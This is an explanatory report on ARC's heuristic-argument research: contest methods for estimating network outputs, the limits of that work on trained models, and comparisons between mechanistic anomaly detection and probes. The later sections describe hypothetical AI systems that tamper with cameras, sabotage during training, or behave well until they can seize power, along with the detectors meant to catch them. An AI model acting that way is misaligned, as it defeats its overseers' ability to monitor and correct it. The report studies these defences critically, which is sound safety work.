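504aldo's program also has limited accuracy. On the entrant's eight test networks, a version with more precise arithmetic could not get the squared error below about 2.07 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling keeps improving with more runs, so it would catch up with the program at about 56 times the contest budget and then overtake it. Under the matching sampling principle, a method must keep up with sampling at every tolerance, which this program does not do.

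### Combining propagation with sampling

Another way to improve the starter kit's method is to average its estimate with one from samples. The entry described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* gives propagation a weight of 0.75 and sampling 0.25. Its sampler runs about 4,000 inputs, pairs each one with its opposite, and adjusts the batch so that its covariances are exactly right.

The average does better than either estimate because their errors are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. If A and B are the squared errors of propagation and sampling, C is the average product of their errors, and w is the weight on propagation, the combined squared error is

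w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C.

In units of 10⁻⁷ on the contest's scale, A is 4.05, B is 10.74 and C is about 0.25. With w = 0.75, the three terms are 2.28, 0.67 and 0.09, so the combined score is 3.04. This is 25% better than propagation alone, even though the sampler's score is 2.7 times as high as propagation's, and lower is better. The entry scored similarly on the grader, at 3.00 × 10⁻⁷.

The entrant fixed the weight before running the full test. The best possible single weight was 0.734, which would have improved the score by only 0.1%. Even choosing the ideal weight for each network, which requires knowing the true answers, would have gained only another 1.7%. Tests on a few networks were misleading here too, since the improvement on the first eight was 32% instead of 25%.

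This gain depends on the scoring floor, which counts a minimum amount of computation even if a method uses less. Propagation uses so little that the sampler can also run within that minimum. Without the floor, the combined method would score about three times worse than propagation alone, because it uses four times as much computation for a 25% lower error.

Adding samples helps much less when the estimate is more accurate. A sampler with a tenth of the budget has a squared error about 560 times that of 504aldo's program. If the two errors were unrelated, the best weighted average of the two estimates would reduce the program's squared error by less than 0.2% and use 40% more computation. 504aldo also considered using samples to correct the program's answer, but this would have required reducing the sampler's variance by a factor of 33 to 300, and the best achievable reduction was a factor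 of 1.5.

### Whether fitted constants count as mechanistic

504aldo's program estimates a network's average outputs without running the network on any input. But some of the numbers in the program came from experiments on other networks, so it isn't obvious that its estimates are deductions from the weights.

504aldo fitted the values of λ to the fuller cumulant calculation on eight public networks, not to sampled answers. Sampled answers did guide other decisions, such as how many directions to keep for older sources. To measure the effect of each change, the entrant ran each of the eight networks on a billion random inputs. Doing that once takes about 120,000 times the contest budget for a single network, and none of that computation counts towards the score.

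The program passes ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method, but it seems to break the stricter rule against generalising without a reason. It relies on new networks following the fourth-order pattern found in eight others, and nobody knows why they should. The matching sampling principle doesn't settle whether the program is mechanistic, because it leaves that term undefined. It also allows a separate estimator for each architecture, so a short table of constants is compatible with its limits on error and running time.

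Some entrants have gone further. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* defends the team's fitted coefficients by comparing them to the ones physicists use to absorb complex processes. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) calls a program "fully sampling-free", although the program's formula for passing through a ReLU layer came from training on random networks. A person can inspect 16 values of λ and look for a reason behind them, but doing this with a large learned formula would be much harder.

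The values of λ make little difference to how 504aldo's program compares with sampling. Its first third-order version had none and scored 2.22 × 10⁻⁸, already 54 times better than pure sampling. In a version that used λ, raising all the values by 10% increased the squared error by 2.3%, and lowering them by 10% slightly reduced it.

The constants matter more outside the contest. The contest's networks all have the same shape and come from the same random distribution, so a pattern found in eight of them will probably hold in the rest. A trained network is not a random draw from a known family, so someone estimating its behaviour might have no similar networks with known answers. They would then need either an explanation of the pattern or a way to calculate the constants from the network itself.

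ARC has a practical reason to make this distinction, because it will award $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC said in its guidelines that it would probably read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first, then choose the one whose new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. The three best scores will earn a total of $80,000, regardless of method.

### What the failed ideas suggest

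504aldo also published a list of 25 dead ends, many of them attempts to discard some of the third-order information. Leaving out even one source made the error about four times larger. Replacing the older sources with a summary of the current layer made it 45 times larger. None of the easily computed quantities the program already calculates could predict what was missing. 504aldo also rebuilt Team Puffi's sampling-free estimator from Phase 1. Its squared error on the new networks was 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, about as large as the error from using the summary.

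The useful third-order information seems to be spread over many neurons and layers, so a program probably can't safely ignore even a small part of it. Correcting the final answer afterwards doesn't work well either. The remaining errors had a correlation below 0.09 with every easily computed quantity that 504aldo tried, and learned corrections reduced them by only about 1%.

504aldo searched about 25 papers for a way around this and found none. Most theory about finite-width networks averages over all possible weights, which makes the third-order cumulants cancel. A contest program has to estimate the averages for one particular network, where those cumulants do not cancel.

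504aldo concluded from these failures that no program that stores third-order information as sources could get down to 15% of the budget at this accuracy. The older sources alone account for about 40% of the program's computation, because it has to rebuild large matrices from them at every layer. This argument applies to only one way of storing the information, and other entrants have apparently found a better one. The leader on 10 September, marius_binner, had a squared error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and used 15.8% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. This is twice as good as 504aldo's score, and the squared error is lower than 504aldo believes a program with the fourth-order rule can reach. Several other leading teams also used about 15% of the budget.

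The list's claims about smaller savings were also too pessimistic. 504aldo had estimated that tuning the matrix multiplication could save at most 4% and that the time limit ruled out even that. Another contestant then changed one line so that Strassen's algorithm would work on smaller blocks, which improved the score by about 3.5%. By one commenter's count, 13 accounts had submitted exact copies of 504aldo's code, so the published method's many leaderboard entries are not independent evidence that it works.

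In June, ARC said it was "very confident" that its methods could be significantly improved, and 504aldo's program confirms this for wide networks of moderate depth. It is less clear what the leaders have added. Their scores are more than 400 times better than pure sampling, far better than any refined sampler achieved in Phase 1, so their programs probably rely mostly on propagation. However, some of the top scores in Phase 1 disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries, and the September leaders had not published their methods. Contestants have until 24 October to submit write-ups, and the organisers have promised a report with the final leaderboard and a classification of the methods.

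## Trained networks: what can be estimated without sampling

All the networks in ARC's contest had random weights. For trained networks, ARC has reported mechanistic estimates that are competitive with sampling on two models, with 10 and 32 parameters, but it has not achieved this on a model with 432.

### Why dropping higher cumulants stops being safe

Cumulant propagation relies on high-order cumulants being small. Wu and colleagues proved that they are small in wide random networks with polynomial activation functions. Averaged over random weights, the squared size of a fourth-order cumulant in a network of width n is at most of order 1/n², and that of a sixth-order cumulant is at most of order 1/n⁴. Training selects weights for the network's behavior, and nothing in that process keeps the high-order cumulants small.

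Suppose a trained network applies its final ReLU to f = x₁x₂x₃, the product of three independent standard normal inputs. f has mean 0 and variance 1, and the network's true average output is 0.254. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.399, which is 57% too high. Correcting for the fourth cumulant, which is 24, lowers the estimate to 0, and correcting for the sixth as well raises it to 4.99. Each correction makes the estimate worse. Widening the hidden layers wouldn't help, because f would still be the same function.

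Knowing that f is a product of three independent standard normal inputs is enough to solve the problem. The average absolute value of a standard normal number is 0.798, and the product is positive half the time, so the answer is 0.798³/2 = 0.254. An estimator for trained networks needs a source for this kind of information.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. Finding the structured part from the finished network alone may be very hard. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer can learn anything about it except its input-output behaviour. Analysing weights obfuscated in this way would be hopeless. Nobody expects ordinary training to do this, but this example is one reason ARC wants to build the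 explanation during training.

### A network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights, which the Alignment Research Center described in 2025, is a network with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the second-layer weights v. The output is

ψ(f(x)), where f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + … ,

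φ and ψ are activation functions, and wᵢ contains the first-layer weights of neuron i.

The final activation ψ makes this hard. When the inputs are Gaussian, every wᵢ·x is exactly Gaussian, so the average of f is a sum of one-dimensional averages, whether or not the weights are trained. The average of ψ(f(x)) depends on the whole distribution of f, which may be as far from Gaussian as the product above.

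ARC set itself two versions of the task. In the first, v can be anything, including the worst possible choice, and the estimator receives an explanation and has to match sampling on average over the random first layer. In the second, v comes from gradient descent, and a program has to write the explanation from a full record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

The method begins by writing f as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a d-dimensional table, or tensor, with n₀ᵈ entries, so 100 inputs give a million entries at degree 3. The cumulants of f follow from these tensors. For example, with a single input and f(x) = ax + b(x² − 1), the variance is a² + 2b² and the third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. Each term corresponds to a different way of joining copies of the coefficients. The term 6a²b joins one quadratic coefficient to two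 linear ones, and 8b³ joins three quadratic coefficients in a triangle. A real network has coefficients of every degree, so each cumulant is an infinite sum of such terms.

ARC's estimator receives the tensors as the explanation rather than calculating them. The explanation may be about as long as v. ARC found the tensors fit within that length if the estimator is compared with sampling that uses fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes a program could learn the tensors alongside gradient descent.

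ARC had not yet solved the infinite sum in the 2025 report. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, ARC needs a faster way to calculate the terms and a way to recognise which are negligible. It reported "substantial partial progress" on this, but could not say whether the finished algorithm would be faster or slower than sampling in practice. Getting from the cumulants of f to the average output may also be difficult, since adding cumulants one order at a time made the estimate worse in the product example.

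The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not reported a solution on its blog since. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed learned networks as a key open problem. In ARC's overview from the same year, the author writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

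### A 10-parameter model, step by step

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied trained models small enough to analyze by hand. *AlgZoo*, which it published in 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a small memory of d neurons. For sequences of n numbers, each network has d + d² + nd parameters.

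| Parameters | Memory neurons | Sequence length | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes |

In a sequence of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the smallest model by hand, and it shows how the trained one works. After the model reads the first number x₀, its memory is (x₀, 0) if x₀ is positive and (0, −x₀) if it is negative. After it reads x₁, the memory in both cases becomes

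(ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)).

This version is always right. If x₁ is larger, only the first entry is above zero and the model picks the position of x₀. If x₀ is larger, only the second entry is above zero and the model picks the position of x₁.

The trained model has the same form, but its weights are slightly off. When x₀ is positive, its memory ends up as

(ReLU(x₁ − px₀), ReLU(rx₀ − x₁)),

with p between 0 and 1 and r at least 1. Its error rate follows from these steps:

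1. If x₁ is above rx₀ or below px₀, only one entry is active, and the signs of the output weights guarantee the right answer.
2. If x₁ is between px₀ and rx₀, both entries are active. The model then compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. It would always be right if they were equal.
3. In the trained model they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the boundary between the model's two answers is therefore tilted away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian.
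4. The same thing happens when x₀ is negative, so there are two thin wedges of wrong answers, with a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. Standard normal inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the model, and it took only a handful of arithmetic operations. Sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to measure an error rate this low to within 10%. The estimate uses the weights, avoids sampling and works on a trained network, so it passes all three tests. But the comparison doesn't count the effort people put into working out the argument. The argument also checks every region in which the model behaves linearly. This model has only six, but the number grows exponentially with depth, so ARC does not expect the approach to keep up with sampling on much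 deeper models.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate without explaining much, for instance if it comes from checking every case separately. ARC therefore has a second measure of quality, surprise accounting, which counts how much coincidence remains unexplained. A result with probability 1/2 counts as one bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/2,048 counts as 11 bits. The total is the surprise in the explanation's own checks plus the surprise that remains about the model's accuracy given the explanation.

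For the 10-parameter model, the Alignment Research Center counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them. It adds 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four regions where only one memory entry is active. In the two remaining regions, a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits each, or 22 in all. The estimate is almost exact, so its accuracy adds almost nothing, and the total is about 40 bits.

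ARC considers a model fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. This standard generally excludes a long list of separately checked cases, but a short argument can meet it. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimization behind this model, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. Nobody has measured the amount of optimization, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgment. The amount is at most the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each weight takes 32 bits.

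In practice, ARC focuses more on squared error for a given amount of compute, which is easier to work with and more relevant to rare failures. ARC also generally expects matching sampling to be easier than reaching full understanding.

### Where the method stops

The 32-parameter model is already deep enough that checking every region would not count as a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates that use different amounts of compute and roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

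A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC added random noise to the model's weights and averaged the squared error over the noisy versions. ARC describes this as a low-compute substitute for averaging over models trained from different random starting points. The result for the 32-parameter model is therefore evidence about that model and versions of it with similar weights, and the method might do worse on a new model trained for the same task.

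ARC has decoded five of the 432-parameter model's 16 memory neurons. Several of these approximately track the largest number so far with one number left out, which helps in finding the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9, and the one that differs, 5, is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron model that is right 99% of the time.

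The trained model has only 16 neurons, and ARC has an approximate account of five of them. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't match anything in the hand-built version. ARC also hasn't worked out how the approximations in its account of the five affect the model's accuracy. It therefore understands part of how the model works, but not enough to calculate that accuracy.

Sampling is hard to beat even for a model this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million and estimate the model's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this kind of performance with mechanistic methods, and says success on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be "a major research breakthrough". Readers who worked on the 432-parameter model described more of its circuits, partly by observing its activations.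 ARC asked one of them to deduce the correlations between neurons from the weights instead.

### Proofs and unproven estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. A stricter way to combine them is to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, a task much like ARC's. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points.

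The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs by reasoning about the weights. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding led to tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, which added up and weakened the guarantees.

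Allowing unproven estimates helps with this problem. Suppose an analysis leaves 400 errors of 0.01 each, of unknown sign. A proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign, for a total error of 4. If the signs are independent, the typical total is only 0.2. A heuristic estimate can assume independence and use the smaller figure.

ARC also argues that demanding proof would rule out estimates that are almost certainly right. Its overview gives the example of estimating the fraction of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. The natural approach is to assume that about half do and that the answers for different numbers are unrelated. The second assumption is unproven, although it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is also unproven. If the assumption turned out to be false, ARC would expect an explanation to correct the estimate.

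But an unproven estimate comes with no guarantee, whereas a proved minimum accuracy holds even if its author missed something about the model.

### Larger trained networks

Outside ARC, some researchers have applied simpler forms of propagation to larger trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fischer and others, who used propagated means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

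*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives exact formulas for the means and covariances after one layer with Gaussian inputs. On a Bayesian network, in which training produces a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, the method's results were about ten times closer to a Monte Carlo reference than those of a leading sampling-free method. This doesn't show that the method is better than sampling with the same amount of compute.

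Kuang and Lin also give an example in which their method fails. A hidden value is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the next neuron switches on only when that value is above 3, which never happens. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. If the neuron were an alarm for dangerous behaviour, the method would estimate a substantial risk where there was none. Training could easily produce sharp switches like this one.

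For the largest models, there is no heuristic estimate to compare with a baseline. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he could give GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems and measure how often it solves them, but could not predict that rate by analysing how the model works. ARC's 2024 experiment used trained transformers, but every method in it needed samples.

### Why ARC's contest used random networks

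An entrant commenting on ARC's contest announcement asked whether ARC would add a leaderboard for trained networks, and why it planned to start with random ones. ARC's researchers agreed that trained models were the real goal. They said a contest on trained networks would be harder to design, because contestants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a program that predicts a network's average output from its weights. Such programs would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat.

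This reply adds another simple baseline for ARC's methods to beat. A fitted predictor reads a network's weights without running it, but relies on patterns in other networks with known answers. Another reader reported training a transformer on the related task of recovering strings that a small network had memorised. The transformer was faster than sampling but slower than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the prompt-search algorithm that Wu and Hilton adapted for one of their importance samplers.

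ARC's researchers said their evidence for the plan was mainly examples where the matching sampling principle seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. They also argued that trained networks contain all the messiness of random ones, plus extra structure. In their view, interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and then run into many small effects they can't account for. They think a good theory of random networks would handle those effects. If no such theory exists, ARC wants to find out early and give up.

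The 432-parameter model partly fits this description, because ARC recognised a few clear features and was left with densely connected neurons. The unstructured errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs are a similar problem. But nobody has shown that these leftovers behave like random weights. Another reader expected the errors in trained models to be non-Gaussian and to have their own structure. If that is right, a method that works perfectly on random networks could still fail on the hardest part of a trained network to explain.

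## Anomaly detection against probes and standard detectors

ARC proposed using heuristic arguments to estimate a network's average behavior and also for mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to tell whether a network reached its answer to a particular input in the normal way. Nobody appears to have built a detector that uses a heuristic argument, so there is no comparison with probes or standard anomaly detectors. When researchers tested simpler methods under the same name on trained language models, features that reflect how a model reaches its answer did no better overall than plain activations.

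### How the detector would work

The Alignment Research Center set out the plan in 2022, using its example of a model that predicts how a diamond in a vault will look on camera. The developers have a trusted set of cases in which the diamond looked safe and really was. The detector would then work in two steps:

1. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why the model so often predicts that the diamond will look safe in the trusted cases.
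2. When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, calculate how much of the prediction this explanation accounts for. If it accounts for too little, flag the input.

A detector based on heuristic arguments would flag an input when the model computes its output in an unusual way. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, it could therefore leave a strange input unflagged if the model handled it normally.

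A few trusted cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed, and a complete explanation would then include tampering as one of the normal reasons. To handle this, ARC chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering. It calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if the set covers at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking cases. For each new input, the detector uses whichever plausibly good set explains the prediction worst.

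Suppose the diamond looks safe in every trusted case: in 90% because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.99% because a lock stops the thief, and in 0.01% because of tampering. Let ε be 0.1%. The first two reasons cover 99.99% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set. They don't explain a new case of tampering, so the detector flags it. A new case in which the lock stops a thief passes, because every plausibly good set must include the lock. However, the detector would also flag a new case of an honest defence that accounted for only 0.05% of trusted cases.

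ARC notes that this scheme works only if the reasons behave like separate terms in a sum. If any group of cases could count as a reason, then for almost any new input, some plausibly good set of reasons would leave it out, and the detector would flag almost everything.

New solutions cause a more serious problem. If the trusted cases include no robberies, a model that stops a robber with a new defence also keeps the diamond safe for an unusual reason, so the detector could flag it. ARC suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps both readings normal by keeping the diamond safe, while a thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could therefore accept a new reason if it affects both sensors through the diamond's safety. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

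### Why there is nothing to compare

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has no anomaly detector based on heuristic arguments. Its 2026 overview lists anomaly detection as optional, and its author writes that they "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. In 2022 ARC was working on a narrower version, detecting backdoors in networks where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance, but it does not appear to have published a working detector for that case. There is therefore no comparison between ARC's approach and simple baselines.

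David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, gives a similar account in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second of three posts about its research. He writes that ARC has nothing close to a working algorithm, which worries him more than any of his specific objections.

His first objection concerns a simplified version of the problem. To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often assumes that developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then any input on which the fast model's answer would differ from the slow model's. The detector has to find these inputs as quickly as the fast model runs, so it can't run the slow one. The rough plan was to match parts of the fast model with parts of the slow one that do the same job.

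Matolcsi doubts that such matches exist. A good chess network often picks the same move as an exhaustive search, but he can't imagine which of its activations would correspond to which steps of the search. If the models can use web search, an explanation of why they agree would also have to include what is online. He concludes that having the trusted model would not help much, even though most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed something like it.

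### Disagreements about what counts as normal

Without a trusted slow model, the detector has to learn what is normal from examples. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that defends the diamond with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would accept this defence but reject tampering with the cameras. He says others at ARC agree that such cases would cause false alarms but expect them to be rare. He thinks even a robber with a slightly different drill might cause one. He also doubts that this disagreement means much until there is an algorithm whose false alarms someone could count.

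ARC had already given a partial answer in 2022. Developers trying to catch a deceptive model can send every flagged input to a slower, more careful check, so the detector doesn't need to recognise which unusual inputs are harmless. This helps if false alarms are rare enough for the slower check to handle.

One ARC proposal for detecting tampering relies on half-finished tampering being easy to spot. If an AI tampers with two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence may let the thief succeed, but the cameras will still agree. A detector could therefore have the model predict what the cameras would show under many partial versions of a plan, and flag the plan if the cameras would disagree.

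Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but sees several problems. The number of partial plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, although he expects an efficient search could deal with this. An AI could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, and half of the hiring plan might not produce a contradiction. ARC's apparent answer is to remove parts of the explanation, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera, instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he can't tell what the model would predict with that fact removed. He says he may be misunderstanding the proposal.

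The proposal also fails if the thief is the one tampering with the cameras. If an AI that protects both cameras carried out only half its plan, one camera would be unprotected and the two would disagree, so the detector would flag an honest defence. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this objection and has no solution to it.

A simple alternative to this idea is to delete parts of a plan at random, or add noise to the model's activations, and see whether the model's predictions become contradictory. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising. They don't need a heuristic argument, so ARC would have to show that an explanation reveals contradictions that random deletions or noise don't.

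His last objection is about models that behave well in training only because they are waiting for a chance to seize power. ARC hopes to flag the moment when such a model turns on its developers, but the model's reason for acting may not change at that moment, since both its good behaviour and its betrayal serve its long-term goal. The model may also have carried out small acts of sabotage in training, which would make sabotage part of the explanation of its normal behaviour.

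ARC argued in 2022 that different mechanisms would explain why the model's answers vary in training and after release. In training, they vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After release, they vary because of its strategy. This distinction is plausible if the decision does stay fixed in training, but it doesn't cover the case where the model was already cheating occasionally.

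### Quirky language models

The main experiments described as mechanistic anomaly detection come from EleutherAI, an AI research group. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in two ways. If the prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, the model should answer as well as it can. If it contains a name from another group, such as Bob, the model should use a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The detector has to identify the Bob cases after seeing only trusted Alice cases.

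EleutherAI had reported an average score of 0.95 on an earlier version of the task, which used only those two names. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. But a detector could score high on that version just by detecting the word "Alice", so the researchers switched to 16 names of each kind. The trusted examples used four Alice-like names and easy questions, while the test examples used 12 new names of each kind and hard questions. On Mistral, this change lowered the score on many tasks and raised it on only one.

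The tasks included arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text, and questions about cities and science. The simplest detector measures how far an input's activations a are from the trusted average μ, using the Mahalanobis distance:

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. This counts a deviation as large only if it is large compared with the normal variation in that direction. For two uncorrelated activations with standard deviations of 1 and 10, deviations of 3 and 10 give a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. Another standard detector, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

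Johnston and his co-authors also applied these detectors to more mechanistic features. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head, a part that moves information between words, gave its average output. A variant called probe shift estimates how much the same change would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from its activations.

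The table shows AUROC scores averaged over the tasks. Every detector had to judge each test example without access to the rest of the test set.

| Features | Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Plain activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
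| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |

The best mechanistic features were ahead by 0.006 on Mistral and behind by 0.025 on Llama. The lead on Mistral is too small to mean much. EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.871 for plain activations with the Mahalanobis distance on that model, while the paper reported 0.816, a difference about nine times the lead. No mechanistic method in the earlier results scored above 0.854. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concluded that none of its new methods "consistently outperform non-mechanistic baselines".

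Plain activations had a clearer advantage when the detector had access to the whole unlabeled test set before flagging anomalies. One such detector finds directions in which the test examples vary more than the trusted ones. On Mistral, it scored 0.936 with plain activations and at most 0.864 with mechanistic features. This setting is easier because many test examples share the same fault and stand out as a group, so access to the test set would help less with a dangerous failure that happens only once.

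### When the detectors worked

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On most arithmetic tasks, the best detector for each model scored close to 1. On questions about city populations, the best detector scored 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama. The researchers say they excluded tasks on which Llama had not properly learned the Bob behaviour. But their detailed results still list some of these tasks, so the Llama averages may include tasks with little or nothing to detect. This can't explain all of Llama's low scores, because the detectors also did poorly on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned the behaviour.

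EleutherAI found that detector performance depended mostly on how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, relative to their total spread. So the detectors worked when anomalous inputs already produced different activations. An explanation-based detector would be most useful when the activations look ordinary but the model uses them differently.

Some results suggest that mechanistic features can help in such cases. Attribution patching did better than plain activations with Mistral on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and probe shift did better with Llama on the sentiment task. For some combinations of model, task and layer, plain activations did no better than chance while attribution patching did slightly better. The reverse was much less common. But combining the two kinds of features did not improve the average score, and nobody has found a way to know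 in advance which kind to trust.

Even a detector with one of the better averages would be weak in practice. If scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 19% of anomalies when it raises false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs that include 100 anomalies, it would catch about 19 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

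EleutherAI also tried the detectors on images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The Mahalanobis distance scored about 0.8 on a standard classifier. On a classifier trained to resist such images, it did no better than chance, and attribution patching did slightly better than chance. After the Llama results, the group made anomaly detection a lower priority.

These results are only weak evidence about ARC's plan, because attribution patching measures which parts of a model matter for an answer but doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does on the trusted data. Like ordinary anomaly detectors, the detectors tested here learned what was normal from a sample of activations or attribution scores and flagged outliers. The experiments do show that a new method has to beat a few lines of standard statistics, and that measuring cause and effect inside a model is not enough to beat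 them reliably.

### Features, mechanisms and weights

EleutherAI also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One detector counted the features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted data. It scored 0.737 on Llama, slightly below plain activations. Across tasks and layers, its scores on Llama correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so it was probably detecting the same differences.

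*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a possible reason, which is that methods like sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, while a model's mechanisms are in its weights. Two inputs can activate the same features even if the model processes them differently. Anomaly detection needs a reliable way to divide a network into separate mechanisms, but it may not need a full description of what each one does.

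*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the weights more directly. The defender receives a finished model and a set of trusted examples, but no information about how the model was trained. The method uses influence functions, which measure how strongly the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights. It flags a new output as anomalous if the output depends on the weights in a way that none of the trusted examples do. This is closer to ARC's idea of a different internal reason, but the method still judges an input by its similarity to known examples and does not produce an explanation that could predict the model's behaviour.

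### Probes and tampering benchmarks

Unlike the other baselines, a probe needs examples of the distinction it is meant to make. Johnston and his co-authors trained one to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob's faulty answers. They based it on a 2024 Anthropic experiment with probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger.

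The probe averaged 0.642 on Mistral, well below the Mahalanobis distance. It scored 0.842 on a task about which hemisphere a city is in but 0.408 on addition, which is worse than guessing. The researchers found it much less effective than Anthropic's probe had been. This may be because Bob uses a faulty rule and isn't deliberately lying, so knowing what a misconception looks like may not help identify his answers.

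This probe could have been stronger. Where the Alice and Bob activations are far apart, a linear probe trained on labelled examples of both would probably do very well. But developers can't label a kind of failure they have never seen, so a fair comparison with an explanation-based detector would have to give both methods the same information, including any labelled anomalies.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for a problem close to ARC's diamond problem. Each example in one dataset is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and three checks then report the vault's shine, hardness and printed description.

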